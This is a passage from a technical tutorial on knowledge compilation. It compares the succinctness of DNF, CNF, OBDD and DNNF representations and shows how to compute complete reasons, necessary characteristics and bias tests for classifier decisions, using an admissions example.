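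The nested forms avoid this blow-up. Different requirements share no variables, so the paired clauses are already a DNNF. They become a d-DNNF if we write each clause as xᵢ ∨ (¬xᵢ ∧ yᵢ). An OBDD needs only two decision nodes per requirement if it tests the variables in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. If it tests all the x's before any of the y's, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of requirements still unmet when it reaches the y's, and each set needs its own node.

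### Quine's bound

The argument about the applicants is a case of a more general one, which Darwiche and Marquis take from the logician W. V. Quine's 1959 work. A prime implicant is *essential* if the OR of all the other prime implicants is not equivalent to the formula. This means that it covers some input that no other prime implicant covers.

Any DNF for the formula needs a term that covers that input. The term is an implicant, so removing literals from it eventually gives a prime implicant. This prime implicant still covers the input, so it must be the essential one. The same term can't also cover the input of a second essential prime implicant, because the second prime implicant would then cover the first one's input too. So a DNF for the formula has at least as many terms as there are essential prime implicants, and by the same reasoning a CNF has at least as many clauses as there are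 essential prime implicates.

The admissions classifier has six prime implicants, and four of them are essential. For example, only e ∧ f ∧ g covers a first-time applicant who passed the exam and has good grades but neither work experience nor a rich hometown. The four-term DNF given earlier is therefore the shortest possible.

Quine's bound can also be useless. Consider the formula that is true if x, y and z are not all equal. It has six prime implicants, each with one plain and one negated variable, such as x ∧ ¬y. None is essential, so the bound is zero, although the shortest DNF has three terms:

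(x ∧ ¬y) ∨ (y ∧ ¬z) ∨ (z ∧ ¬x).

At least three terms are necessary. No implicant covers two of the three inputs that make exactly one variable true, so each of these inputs needs its own term. *On the gap between ess(f) and cnf_size(f)* (Hellerstein and Kletenik, 2013) studies the CNF version of this more flexible bound, including how far it can fall below the minimum number of clauses.

### Parity

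The parity function is true if an odd number of its n variables are true. An OBDD can compute it by tracking only whether the number of true variables so far is odd or even. It needs one node for the first variable, two for each later variable, and two for the final answers, for a total of 2n + 1. Bova (2015) gives the same figure in *Knowledge Compilation*.

Parity is close to the worst case for a DNF. If a term leaves out a variable, flipping that variable changes the parity but not whether the term is true, so the term can be true when the parity is even. Every implicant therefore mentions all n variables and covers a single input. Half of the 2ⁿ inputs have odd parity, so the DNF needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms. (Darwiche and Marquis print 2ⁿ in their proof, but this slip doesn't affect their conclusion, and their own four-variable example has eight terms.) A CNF needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ clauses, one to rule out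 each input with even parity. With 20 variables, the OBDD has 41 nodes, while a DNF needs 524,288 terms and a CNF needs as many clauses.

OBDDs can also be exponentially larger than flat formulas. To show this, Darwiche and Marquis use a function from a 1987 book by Wegener that tests whether a directed graph on n points contains a certain kind of clique, a group of points that are all connected to one another. Each of the n² possible arrows is a variable. The function has only about n³ prime implicants, but every OBDD for it is exponentially large. The same is true of free binary decision diagrams (FBDDs), which may test the variables in a different order on each path as long as no path tests the same one twice. FBDDs can also be negated quickly, so the negated function, which has only about n³ prime implicates, has no small OBDD either.

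### A short DNF with a long list of prime implicants

Moving from DNF to IP can be just as expensive as moving from CNF to DNF. Take the three-term formula

(p₁ ∧ q₁) ∨ (p₂ ∧ q₂) ∨ (¬p₁ ∧ ¬p₂).

Its three terms are prime implicants, and so are q₁ ∧ ¬p₂, ¬p₁ ∧ q₂ and q₁ ∧ q₂. The formula is true whenever both q's are true, because if either p is also true, it completes a pair, and if neither is, the third term is true.

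With k pairs, we can replace any subset of the literals in the last term ¬p₁ ∧ ... ∧ ¬pₖ with the corresponding q's. This gives 2ᵏ prime implicants, and the k pairs themselves make the total 2ᵏ + k. With 20 pairs, a DNF of 21 terms has 1,048,596 prime implicants. This example is the mirror image of Darwiche and Marquis's example from the previous section, with m = 1.

Chandra and Markowsky (1978), in *On the Number of Prime Implicants*, prove that a DNF with t terms has at most 2ᵗ prime implicants, and they find examples with 2^(t/2). *k term DNF* gives the exact maximum as 2ᵗ − 1 and credits the proofs to several authors who worked independently. The family above reaches more than half of that maximum, so no DNF with the same number of terms can have twice as many prime implicants.

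Chandra and Markowsky also bound the number of prime implicants by the number of variables. There are 3ⁿ possible terms over n variables, since each variable can be plain, negated or absent. A function has at most on the order of 3ⁿ/√n prime implicants, and some functions have at least on the order of 3ⁿ/n, a surprisingly large share of all terms. *On the Structure and the Number of Prime Implicants of 2-CNFs* (2014) describes one such function, the OR of all terms with n/3 plain and n/3 negated variables. It is true if at least a third of the variables are true and at least a third are false. For n = 3, this is the "not all equal" formula.

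For n = 30, the function has more than five trillion prime implicants, but an OBDD can represent it with fewer than 500 nodes because it only has to count the true variables. A classifier can therefore follow a rule that fits in one sentence and still have too many sufficient conditions to print.

### Why small DNNFs for all CNFs would be astonishing

The lower bounds so far are all for flat formulas and OBDDs, where we can see directly what a term or a node has to do. DNNFs are harder to analyse because they can nest and reuse parts in many ways. In 2002, Darwiche and Marquis could show that DNNF is not at least as succinct as CNF only by assuming that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse. Their argument, which relies on a result by Selman and Kautz and by Cadoli and Donini, goes roughly as follows.

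There are 8 · n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 possible clauses with three literals over n variables, or 32,480 for n = 30. For each clause C, we add a new variable s and form the clause ¬s ∨ C. Uₙ is the CNF made of all these longer clauses. Setting s to true imposes C, and setting it to false makes C irrelevant. We can therefore turn Uₙ into any CNF with three literals per clause over these n variables by choosing values for the new variables. The size of Uₙ is still polynomial in n.

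Suppose that every CNF has an equivalent DNNF of polynomial size. Then Uₙ has such a DNNF, Dₙ. To find out whether a CNF with three literals per clause is consistent, we can condition Dₙ on the switch settings for that CNF and test whether the result is consistent. Both steps take polynomial time on a DNNF. Since this consistency problem is NP-complete, we could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, given the right Dₙ for each input length.

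This doesn't prove that P = NP, because there may be no quick way to find Dₙ even if it exists. But Karp and Lipton showed in 1980 that its existence alone would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its second level. The argument therefore rules out small formulas, not just fast compilers, unless the hierarchy collapses.

Similar reasoning separates DNF from d-DNNF. The negation of Uₙ is a DNF. If it had a small d-DNNF, we could set the switches and test whether the result is valid, which would tell us whether the original CNF is inconsistent.

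### A proof without the assumption

In *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas* (2014), Bova, Capelli and colleagues removed the assumption for CNF and DNNF. They start from a graph, treat each point as a variable, and write a clause x ∨ y for every edge between x and y. An input satisfies this CNF if the points it makes true form a *vertex cover*, a set that includes at least one end of every edge.

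The paired clauses are also a CNF of this kind, and they have a small DNNF because their graph consists of n separate edges. A connected graph also gives a small DNNF if removing a few points disconnects it, since we can split into cases on those points and then treat the pieces separately. Bova and colleagues therefore use *expander graphs*, which have few edges but can't be separated into large pieces by removing only a few points. In their graphs each point has at most three edges, and any set S of at most half the points has at least c|S| neighbours outside S, for some fixed c > 0.

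The proof counts how many satisfying inputs a single node of the DNNF can handle. The formula contains no negation, and one can show that the DNNF doesn't need any either. If we choose one branch at every OR and keep all branches at every AND, the remaining leaves form a term, so a DNNF is in effect a huge DNF whose terms share parts. For each term, the part of the DNNF that produces it contains a node v with between a quarter and half of all the variables below it. Because the formula's graph is an expander, many edges that share no endpoints connect variables below v to variables that are not below v.

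Take one of these edges, with x below v and y elsewhere. Either every term that passes through v contains x, or every such term contains y. Otherwise, some term through v would lack x and another would lack y. Combining the part below v from the term without x with the rest of the term without y would give a term of the DNNF that contains neither, which is impossible because every term must satisfy the clause x ∨ y.

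The node v therefore forces one end of each of these edges to be true, which fixes at least cn/18 variables in a graph with n points. At most 8/9 of the vertex covers contain any given point. Removing the point from a cover that contains it and adding its three neighbours gives another cover, and at most 2³ = 8 covers can lead to the same result, since they differ only in which of the neighbours they already had. Each further point that v forces to be true shrinks the share by another factor of 8/9. A single node can therefore handle only an exponentially small share of the satisfying inputs, so the DNNF needs exponentially many nodes to handle them all.

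The result describes how size grows and gives little information about formulas of practical size. For 1,000 variables and c = 1, the largest value possible, the counting argument guarantees only that the smallest DNNF has at least about 700 nodes, fewer than the number of clauses the CNF can have. The smallest DNNF may be far larger, but the proof doesn't show it.

Bova and Slivovsky (2014) had used the same formulas in *On Compiling Structured CNFs to OBDDs* to prove an exponential lower bound for OBDDs. The extension to DNNF also changes two entries in the table of operations, negation and the conjunction of any number of formulas, from "hard" to "long". An OR of paired terms x ∧ y, one for each edge of an expander, is a short DNNF, but every DNNF for its negation is exponentially large. Every clause is also a short DNNF, but the conjunction of an expander's clauses has no short DNNF.

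### From nodes to rectangles

Bova, Capelli and colleagues replaced this custom-made counting with a general method in *Knowledge Compilation Meets Communication Complexity* (2016). It uses the rectangles from the previous section, which combine settings of two separate groups of variables. A rectangle is *balanced* if each group has between a third and two thirds of the variables.

The inputs that a DNNF accepts through a node v form a rectangle, because any way of satisfying the part below v can be combined with any way of satisfying the rest. A DNNF of size s therefore gives at most s balanced rectangles that together cover exactly the inputs that satisfy the formula. *A characterization of efficiently compilable constraint languages* (2023) states a version of this result. For a d-DNNF, one can also choose the rectangles so that no two overlap, as *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge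 Compilation* (2020) explains. Each rectangle may divide the variables differently, unlike in a structured DNNF.

The paired clauses require at least 2ⁿ rectangles if every rectangle has to put all the x's in one group and all the y's in the other. Any two of the 2ⁿ applicants who bring exactly one document per requirement differ on some requirement, where one brings only x and the other only y. A rectangle containing both would also contain the two applicants we get by swapping their x's. One of these has neither document for that requirement, so the office would reject her. Each of the 2ⁿ applicants therefore needs a different rectangle. *Connecting Width and Structure in Knowledge Compilation (Extended Version)* (2017) derives this bound from a known result about communication.

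A DNNF for the paired clauses avoids this by keeping each x in the same group as its y. An expander doesn't allow such a grouping, because every balanced division of its vertices separates the endpoints of many edges.

With this method, Bova and colleagues took lower bounds directly from research on communication and proved that some functions have small DNNFs but only exponentially large d-DNNFs. Darwiche and Marquis had needed the assumption about the polynomial hierarchy to show that DNNF is strictly more succinct than d-DNNF. A function with a small DNNF need not have a small DNF, though, so this separation alone doesn't remove the asterisk for DNF. The 2014 paper and Bova's 2015 slides both list an unconditional proof for DNF as an open problem.

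### The question marks of 2002

Darwiche and Marquis did not know whether DNNF and d-DNNF are at least as succinct as PI. The expander formulas of 2014 show that neither is. Every clause in these formulas consists of two unnegated variables, so the formulas are already in PI form, but they have no small DNNF and therefore no small d-DNNF.

The 2002 paper also leaves open whether every IP formula has a small d-DNNF. We can answer this too with the switches from the conditional argument. For every pair of variables xᵢ and xⱼ, we take a term s ∧ xᵢ ∧ xⱼ with its own switch s, and we join all these terms by OR. This DNF is in IP form because it has no negations and no term contains another. If it had a small d-DNNF, we could set the switches to get any OR of pairs and count its models in polynomial time. That counting problem is #P-complete, so we could again solve every problem in NP using one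 small formula per input length, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

The last question mark concerns lists of admissible inputs, such as the list of the 12 admissible applicants. Even when such a list is short, the list of prime implicates can be long. Suppose a classifier with 40 features accepts only 20 inputs, and each of these makes two features true that are false in the other 19. Take a clause that joins 20 features by OR, one from each input's pair. Every accepted input satisfies this clause, but if any feature is removed from it, the input that feature came from no longer does. The clause is therefore a prime implicate, and there are 2²⁰ such clauses.

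### Results from 2025

Recent work has mostly compared newer languages and refined the methods for proving lower bounds. Calí and Razgon (2025), in *On complexity of restricted fragments of Decision DNNF*, prove that OBDDs with extra AND nodes whose parts share no variables can be exponentially smaller than ordinary OBDDs. They find this somewhat surprising because adding the same kind of node to FBDDs saves much less. An ordinary FBDD can always represent the same function at quasi-polynomial size, which grows like n^(log n).

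*Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* (2025) treats covering a function with rectangles as a two-player game that adds one rectangle per round. For a family of constraints on a graph with n points, it shows that any DNNF has size at least (n/k)^Ω(k), where k is a parameter of the constraints and Ω(k) means at least a constant times k. The exponent grows with k, so no fixed power of n bounds the size for all k.

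Bova asked in 2015 whether any language permits quick counting but is incomparable with d-DNNF in succinctness. One candidate is the extended affine decision tree, which permits quick counting and whose nodes can test the parity of several variables at once. *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (2025) proves that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, some functions have a small extended affine decision tree but no small d-DNNF.

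## How is the complete reason for one decision computed?

Darwiche and Hirth (2020) defined the complete reason for a decision as the OR of all its sufficient reasons. There are often too many sufficient reasons to list. In the earlier checklist with 20 requirements and two acceptable documents for each, an applicant who brings all 40 documents has 2²⁰ sufficient reasons for being accepted, but the complete reason is just the CNF with 20 clauses. Practical methods therefore compute the complete reason directly from the class formula, without listing the sufficient reasons.

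### Quantifying a literal

Darwiche and Marquis showed in 2021 that a single logical operation, *universal literal quantification*, produces the complete reason. Let D|x stand for the formula D with x fixed to true, and D|¬x for D with x fixed to false. The operation is then

∀x · D = (D|x) ∧ (x ∨ (D|¬x)).

This comes from a way of splitting any formula into two cases:

D = (¬x ∨ (D|x)) ∧ (x ∨ (D|¬x)).

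If x is true, the second half holds automatically and the first half reduces to D|x. If x is false, the first half holds automatically and the second half reduces to D|¬x. Quantifying x deletes the ¬x from the first half, and quantifying ¬x deletes the x from the second half.

The deletion doesn't affect inputs with x. Inputs without x now have to satisfy both D|x and D|¬x, which means satisfying D whichever value x has. The operator therefore discards the admitted applicants who get in only because they lack x, and keeps all the others.

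For example, quantifying ¬f in the admissions classifier keeps every admitted repeat applicant and discards the three first-time applicants without a rich hometown, whom the classifier would reject if they had applied before.

We can quantify several literals in any order. An input satisfies the result if it satisfies D no matter which of the features that disagree with the quantified literals we flip. Checking one flip at a time isn't enough, because an input with both x and y true still satisfies x ∨ y after we flip either feature, but not after we flip both. Quantifying ¬x therefore turns x ∨ y into y, and then quantifying ¬y gives "false".

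To get the complete reason for Luna's admission, we quantify all five of her literals:

∀e, ¬f, g, r, w · D.

An applicant satisfies this formula if the features she shares with Luna are enough for the classifier to admit her, whatever values her other features take. Darwiche and Ji call the decisions on her and Luna *congruent*, meaning that they are the same and have a common justification.

This agrees with the 2020 definition. If some of Luna's features guarantee admission, everyone who has them satisfies the quantified formula. Conversely, the quantified formula implies D, and we can write it using only Luna's literals. Its prime implicants are therefore exactly her sufficient reasons.

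### Pushing the quantifier inwards

Applying the definition directly is impractical because each quantified literal produces two copies of the formula, so 40 features could produce 2⁴⁰ copies, about a trillion. But quantification is easy when the formula is a single literal, because ∀x turns ¬x into "false" and leaves every other literal unchanged. So it would help to push the quantifier down to the literals.

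We can always push it through an AND:

∀x · (α ∧ β) = (∀x · α) ∧ (∀x · β).

This holds because an input satisfies α ∧ β for both values of x exactly when it satisfies each of α and β for both values.

The same step can fail for an OR. The formula x ∨ ¬x is always true, and it stays true when we quantify x. But if we quantify the two parts separately, we get x ∨ false, which is x. The results differ because an input may satisfy an OR for both values of x, but through a different part each time. This can't happen if only one part contains x, since flipping x then has no effect on the other part. So we can quantify the parts of an OR separately whenever they don't share x.

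An NNF is *OR-decomposable* if no two parts joined by an OR share a variable. In such a formula, we can push every quantifier down to the literals, so we compute the complete reason by replacing each literal that disagrees with the instance with "false". This takes linear time. The result is also OR-decomposable and contains only literals that agree with the instance.

The rule for the office building, b ∧ (s ∨ (a ∧ h)), is OR-decomposable. The nested admissions formula,

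[e ∧ ((f ∧ (g ∨ w)) ∨ (¬f ∧ r))] ∨ (g ∧ r ∧ w),

is not, because f appears on both sides of one OR while g, r and w appear on both sides of another. If we replace f by "false" anyway, we are left with

(e ∧ ¬f ∧ r) ∨ (g ∧ r ∧ w).

These are only two of Luna's four sufficient reasons. For example, the formula wrongly leaves out a first-time applicant with no work experience who passed the exam, has good grades and comes from a rich hometown. She shares e, g and r with Luna, and those three are enough for the same decision.

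### Luna's case, clause by clause

In a CNF, each OR joins single literals. If no clause contains both a variable and its negation, the CNF is OR-decomposable. A clause that does contain both is always true, so we can delete it first. We then remove the literals that disagree with the instance from each remaining clause.

| Clause of the classifier | Crossed out for Luna | What remains |
|---|---|---|
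| e ∨ g | nothing | e ∨ g |
| e ∨ r | nothing | e ∨ r |
| e ∨ w | nothing | e ∨ w |
| f ∨ r | f | r |
| ¬f ∨ g ∨ w | nothing | ¬f ∨ g ∨ w |

The clause r makes e ∨ r redundant, which leaves

(e ∨ g) ∧ (e ∨ w) ∧ r ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w).

This is the complete reason given in the first section. Any CNF for the classifier yields an equivalent complete reason, so this one works even though it lacks one of the classifier's prime implicates, g ∨ r ∨ w.

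To explain a rejection, we have to start from a formula for the rejected applicants. Darwiche and Marquis give one for this classifier:

(¬e ∨ f ∨ ¬r) ∧ (¬e ∨ ¬f ∨ ¬g) ∧ (¬e ∨ ¬f ∨ ¬w) ∧ (¬g ∨ ¬r ∨ ¬w).

If Luna didn't come from a rich hometown but was otherwise the same, the classifier would reject her. Crossing out the literals that disagree with her new description leaves ¬r, ¬f, ¬f and ¬r, so the complete reason is ¬f ∧ ¬r, meaning that she has applied before and doesn't come from a rich hometown.

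Darwiche and Marquis extend the method to groups of people about whom the classifier makes the same decision. It rejects every repeat applicant who failed the exam and doesn't come from a rich hometown, whatever her grades and work experience. Since the group leaves these last two features open, we quantify both literals of each, which means crossing out g, ¬g, w and ¬w wherever they occur. We also cross out e, f and r, because they disagree with the group's description. The result is

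¬r ∧ (¬e ∨ ¬f).

So the lack of a rich hometown is essential to the group's rejection, and either of the other two features is enough to complete the explanation.

### Why a DNF offers no such shortcut

If a DNF lists every prime implicant, we can treat it in a similar way, by keeping the terms that agree with the instance and deleting the rest. The admissions classifier has six prime implicants, and deleting the two that contain f leaves exactly Luna's four sufficient reasons. The method can fail if the DNF omits some prime implicants. For example, deleting the two terms that contain f from the classifier's four-term DNF gives the same incomplete result for Luna as before. As we have seen, the full list of prime implicants can be exponentially longer than the DNF.

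No method can compute the complete reason in polynomial time for every DNF, unless P = NP. If one could, we could take any DNF and any input that satisfies it, compute the complete reason for that input, and evaluate the result on the opposite input, which differs on every feature. Because the two inputs share no feature values, the opposite input satisfies the complete reason only if no features are needed to make the DNF true, which means that the DNF is valid. We could therefore test the validity of DNFs in polynomial time, and that problem is coNP-complete.

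Keeping only the terms of a DNF that agree with the input can give the wrong complete reason. Our earlier example, x ∨ (¬x ∧ y) ∨ ¬y, is valid, so the complete reason for the input with x and y both true is "true". Keeping only the terms that agree with this input gives x, which wrongly implies that the decision depends on x.

A DNF is still useful if it describes the other class. Negating a DNF for the rejected applicants turns each term into a clause and gives a CNF for the admitted ones, so this DNF is a better starting point for explaining an admission than a DNF for the admitted applicants. More generally, negation swaps AND with OR, so it turns an AND-decomposable formula for one class into an OR-decomposable formula for the other. Darwiche and Ji use this to explain the decisions of classifiers represented as SDDs, which are quick to negate.

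### Decision trees and graphs

A decision tree contains the paths to every class, so we can read both lists from it. We could turn each path to "reject" into a clause and proceed as above, but Darwiche and Ji give a formula that works directly on the tree.

Take a node that tests X and leads to subtree α if X is true and to β if it is false. We have been writing such a node as (X ∧ α) ∨ (¬X ∧ β), where the parts of the OR share X. An equivalent form is

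(¬X ∨ α) ∧ (X ∨ β).

If no path tests X twice, X does not appear in α or β, so this version is OR-decomposable. For an instance where X is true, we replace ¬X with "false" to get α ∧ (X ∨ β), and we treat α and β the same way.

This gives a procedure that starts at the leaves. We write "true" at each leaf with the instance's class and "false" at every other leaf. At each test, we AND the result from the branch that matches the instance with (the instance's literal OR the result from the other branch). We do this even at nodes that the instance never reaches.

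For the admissions classifier, we can use a tree that tests the exam first. If the applicant passed, the tree tests whether she is applying for the first time. It admits a first-time applicant if she has good grades and otherwise looks at her work experience, and it decides about a repeat applicant by her hometown. If she failed the exam, the tree tests grades, hometown and work experience in turn and rejects her as soon as one is missing. For Luna the results are as follows:

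- The test of work experience for first-time applicants gives true ∧ (w ∨ false), which is w.
- The test of grades above it gives true ∧ (g ∨ w), which is g ∨ w.
- The test of hometown for repeat applicants gives r.
- The test of whether she is a first-time applicant combines these. Luna isn't, so it gives r ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w).
- The three tests for applicants who failed the exam give g ∧ r ∧ w.

At the root, Luna takes the branch for those who passed, so the complete reason is

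r ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w) ∧ (e ∨ (g ∧ r ∧ w)).

The last part expands to (e ∨ g) ∧ (e ∨ r) ∧ (e ∨ w), and r makes the middle clause redundant, so the whole formula is equivalent to the CNF we found before. We don't need to expand it, though, and on a large tree the nested version can be much shorter.

The procedure also works on a decision graph, in which branches may merge. We compute the result for each node once and reuse it, so both the running time and the size of the complete reason are linear in the size of the graph. OBDDs and FBDDs are special cases of decision graphs.

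With a small adjustment, the formula also covers features with several values. One of Darwiche and Ji's examples is an admissions graph that distinguishes low, medium and high grade averages (GPAs). It rejects an applicant who scored below 1450 on the SAT, has a medium GPA and failed both the essay and the interview. The complete reason is equivalent to

failed interview ∧ (failed essay ∨ (SAT below 1450 ∧ medium GPA)).

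If there are more than two classes, we may want to know why an input did not end up in a particular class. To find out, we write "false" at the leaves of that class and "true" at all other leaves, then follow the same steps. In another example, two features together explain why an input is in the second of three classes, but only one of them explains why it is not in the third.

### Consensus and filtering

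Darwiche and Hirth found a linear-time method in 2020, before anyone had defined universal literal quantification. It applies to *Decision-DNNF*, an AND-decomposable NNF in which every OR has the form (X ∧ α) ∨ (¬X ∧ β). Every OBDD is easy to convert to this form, and so is a formula in which some ANDs join independent parts of the problem, which a plain decision graph doesn't allow. The version of the admissions classifier with mutually exclusive cases, which we used for counting, is a Decision-DNNF.

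The method has two steps. The first, *consensus*, adds a third part to every OR:

(X ∧ α) ∨ (¬X ∧ β) ∨ (α ∧ β).

This doesn't change which inputs satisfy the formula, since an input that satisfies both α and β already satisfies it whatever the value of X. The second step, *filtering*, replaces every literal that is inconsistent with the instance by "false".

Take the part of the admissions classifier that applies to people who passed the exam, (f ∧ (g ∨ w)) ∨ (¬f ∧ r). Consensus adds (g ∨ w) ∧ r. When we then filter for Luna, the part with f disappears and we are left with

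(¬f ∧ r) ∨ ((g ∨ w) ∧ r),

which is equivalent to r ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w), just as in the tree. Without the consensus step, only ¬f ∧ r would have survived. We would have lost the reasons that don't depend on whether Luna has applied before.

In general, if the instance has X, the two steps turn the OR into (X ∧ α) ∨ (α ∧ β). This equals α ∧ (X ∨ β), the formula we derived for decision trees. Darwiche and Marquis point out that the 2020 algorithm universally quantifies literals, which its inventors had not realised.

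A tree or an OBDD is easy to negate, but according to Darwiche and Ji a Decision-DNNF is not, so we need a second Decision-DNNF for the rejected applicants.

### One evaluation for each question

The formula these methods produce is generally not AND-decomposable, because α and β in α ∧ (X ∨ β) may share variables. Without that property, even consistency is hard to check for an ordinary NNF. But a complete reason is monotone, meaning each variable appears with only one value, so the parts of an AND cannot contradict each other. Darwiche and Hirth show that one can therefore test both consistency and validity in linear time.

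We can answer many questions about a decision by plugging values into its complete reason. To test whether some of Luna's features guarantee her admission, we set their literals to true and all her other literals to false. They do if the formula comes out true. For example, e ∧ g ∧ r passes this test, but e ∧ g fails because the clause r is then false.

A *necessary characteristic* is a feature value that appears in every sufficient reason. To test a feature value, we set it to false and all the others to true. If the formula is then false, the feature value is necessary. Luna's only necessary characteristic is r. Finding them all takes one pass through the formula per feature.

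Flipping one necessary characteristic always changes the decision, but flipping several together may leave it unchanged. Darwiche and Hirth give the example (x ∧ y ∧ z) ∨ (¬x ∧ ¬y ∧ z). For the input where x, y and z are all true, the only sufficient reason is x ∧ y ∧ z, so all three characteristics are necessary. Flipping x or y alone changes the decision. Flipping both leaves the decision unchanged, but the reason for it becomes ¬x ∧ ¬y ∧ z.

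**Dependence on protected features.** As we saw with Luna's hometown, a decision depends on protected features exactly when every sufficient reason contains one. To check this without listing the reasons, we set the protected literals to false and all the others to true. If the formula is then false, the decision is biased. For Luna, setting r to false is enough.

It is important to set all the protected literals to false at once. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier that admits people with good grades who also passed the exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Bob failed the exam but has the other three features. The complete reason for his admission is

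good grades ∧ (male ∨ rich hometown).

The classifier still admits him if we change only his sex or only his hometown, but rejects him if we change both. An audit that changes one protected feature at a time would therefore find nothing wrong.

An unbiased decision can also reveal that the classifier is biased. Robin, another applicant, has all five features of the admissions classifier. Her admission doesn't depend on her hometown (r), because e ∧ f ∧ g is enough. But e ∧ g ∧ r is also a sufficient reason for it. Since that reason is minimal, e ∧ g alone doesn't guarantee admission, so hometown must decide the outcome for some applicant with e and g, such as Luna.

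A classifier can be biased even when the complete reason for a decision doesn't depend on a protected feature. April has everything except a rich hometown, and the complete reason the biased classifier admits her is e ∧ f ∧ (g ∨ w), which doesn't involve hometown. The circuit that Darwiche and Hirth obtain for April does include her hometown, but her hometown doesn't affect the formula's value. So we have to run the test to judge bias, because checking whether the protected feature appears in the formula isn't reliable.

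With a CNF, we can also find every biased decision at once. Darwiche and Marquis do this by quantifying the protected feature itself, which means crossing out both r and ¬r in the class formula. This leaves

e ∧ f ∧ (g ∨ w),

which describes the applicants who get in regardless of hometown. Six of the 12 admissible applicants satisfy it. The other six owe their admission to a rich hometown: four are repeat applicants who passed the exam, and two failed the exam but have good grades and work experience. Each of these six has a counterpart whom the classifier rejects and who differs only in hometown. In total, 12 of the classifier's 32 possible decisions are biased.

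To check whether Luna would still be admitted if some of her features changed, we set the literals for those features to false and keep the others true. If the formula is true, she is still admitted. For example, she would be admitted even if she had no work experience and were applying for the first time, because e, g and r remain true. If the formula is false and only one feature changes, the decision changes too. If it is false and several features change, we have to run the classifier on the new description, because it might admit her for a new reason.

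We can also ask why a decision would stand even if some features changed. Darwiche and Hirth (2022), in *On the (Complete) Reasons Behind Decisions*, the journal version of their paper, allow us to say that a classifier made a decision "because" of some features only if these form the sole sufficient reason. To verify a statement of the form "the decision would stand even if A, because B", we make the change A, compute the complete reason for the new description, and check that it is the single term B.

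Suppose that Luna had failed the exam. Crossing out e and f in the classifier's CNF leaves g ∧ r ∧ w. We can therefore say that she would be admitted even if she had failed the exam, because she has good grades, a rich hometown and work experience. If she had passed the exam but had no work experience, the complete reason would be

e ∧ r ∧ (¬f ∨ g).

Luna would still be admitted, but this formula has two sufficient reasons, one with ¬f and one with g, so by Darwiche and Hirth's standard the decision has no single "because". The same is true of her actual admission, which has four sufficient reasons.

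## Is a decision better explained by its sufficient reasons, its necessary reasons or one nested formula?

Luna's admission has four sufficient reasons and four necessary reasons. Either list is enough to reconstruct her complete reason, and so is a nested formula, so we can write the same explanation in three ways:

| Form | Luna's complete reason | Literals |
|---|---|---|
| DNF of sufficient reasons | (e ∧ g ∧ r) ∨ (e ∧ r ∧ w) ∨ (e ∧ ¬f ∧ r) ∨ (g ∧ r ∧ w) | 12 |
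| CNF of necessary reasons | r ∧ (e ∨ g) ∧ (e ∨ w) ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w) | 8 |
| Nested formula | r ∧ [(e ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w)) ∨ (g ∧ w)] | 7 |

The DNF is useful if Luna wants to know what guarantees her admission. Her exam result, grades and hometown are enough, whatever else is true of her. The CNF is useful if she wants to know what would have changed the outcome, such as a different hometown, or a failed exam together with poor grades. The nested formula is the shortest, but she would have to work out both kinds of reason from it.

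All three are short here. For a larger classifier, one list can have billions of entries while the other fits on a page, and which one is longer depends on the classifier and the input. So it makes sense for a program to store the nested formula and write out a list, or part of one, only when someone needs it.

### What monotonicity changes

A complete reason is monotone because any feature in it appears only with the value it has in the instance. Changing more of an applicant's features to match Luna's can therefore never turn the formula from true to false. This avoids several difficulties that arise with NNF, DNF and CNF formulas in general.

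A formula can have several different DNFs. The admissions classifier has a four-term DNF that leaves out two of its six prime implicants, including e ∧ g ∧ r. In a complete reason, however, no sufficient reason is redundant. For example, an applicant who shares only e, g and r with Luna is a first-time applicant without work experience. Another of Luna's sufficient reasons could cover this applicant only if it used no features besides e, g and r, but then e ∧ g ∧ r would not be minimal. In the classifier, e ∧ f ∧ g covers this applicant and makes e ∧ g ∧ r redundant, but that term can't appear in Luna's complete reason because f is not one of her features. The same argument applies to every sufficient reason, so each is essential in Quine's sense, and the shortest DNF of a complete reason is the list of all of them, the IP form. Similarly, the shortest CNF is the list of necessary reasons,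 the PI form.

We can get the sufficient reasons from a nested complete reason by multiplying it out into a DNF and deleting every term that contains another. This method could miss some prime implicants of a formula that isn't monotone.

Plugging in values once, as we did earlier to test terms, answers four of the eight queries:

| Question | Literals set to true | Literals set to false | "Yes" if the result is |
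|---|---|---|---|
| Is the formula consistent? | all | none | true |
| Is it valid? | none | all | true |
| Does a term guarantee it? | those in the term | all others | true |
| Does a clause follow from it? | all others | those in the clause | false |

For example, if we set e and g to false and Luna's other literals to true, her complete reason is false, so it implies e ∨ g. If we set only e or only g to false, it is true, so it implies neither e nor g alone. Therefore, e ∨ g is a necessary reason.

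These tests take linear time on a monotone NNF, however deeply it is nested, but none of them can be done in polynomial time on an ordinary NNF unless P = NP. Darwiche and Hirth also show that negating a monotone NNF or forgetting a feature takes linear time and that the result is still monotone.

Counting remains hard. Nine applicants satisfy Luna's complete reason, meaning that the classifier admits them on grounds they share with her, but finding such a number is #P-complete in general. As we saw earlier, even a rough estimate can be NP-hard to get from a CNF without negation, but not from a DNF, so the list of sufficient reasons is better for estimating the count.

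It is also hard to tell whether two nested formulas are equivalent. With two lists of sufficient reasons, or two lists of necessary reasons, we only have to check whether the lists are the same. For nested monotone formulas, the problem is coNP-complete, because we can use it to check whether an arbitrary DNF is valid. Take x ∨ (¬x ∧ y) ∨ ¬y. We replace ¬x and ¬y with new variables x′ and y′, which gives a monotone formula M, and define

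A = (x ∨ x′) ∧ (y ∨ y′)

B = (x ∧ x′) ∨ (y ∧ y′).

An input that satisfies A makes at least one variable of each pair true. If it makes both variables of some pair true, it satisfies B. Otherwise exactly one variable of each pair is true, and the input corresponds to an ordinary input of the original DNF. So A is equivalent to A ∧ (M ∨ B) exactly when the original DNF is valid. If somebody tidies up a nested complete reason by hand, then, there may be no quick way to confirm that it still means the same. (The formula in this proof isn't OR-decomposable, so the proof doesn't cover the formulas that we get from decision trees and graphs.)

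### Which lower bounds apply to a single decision?

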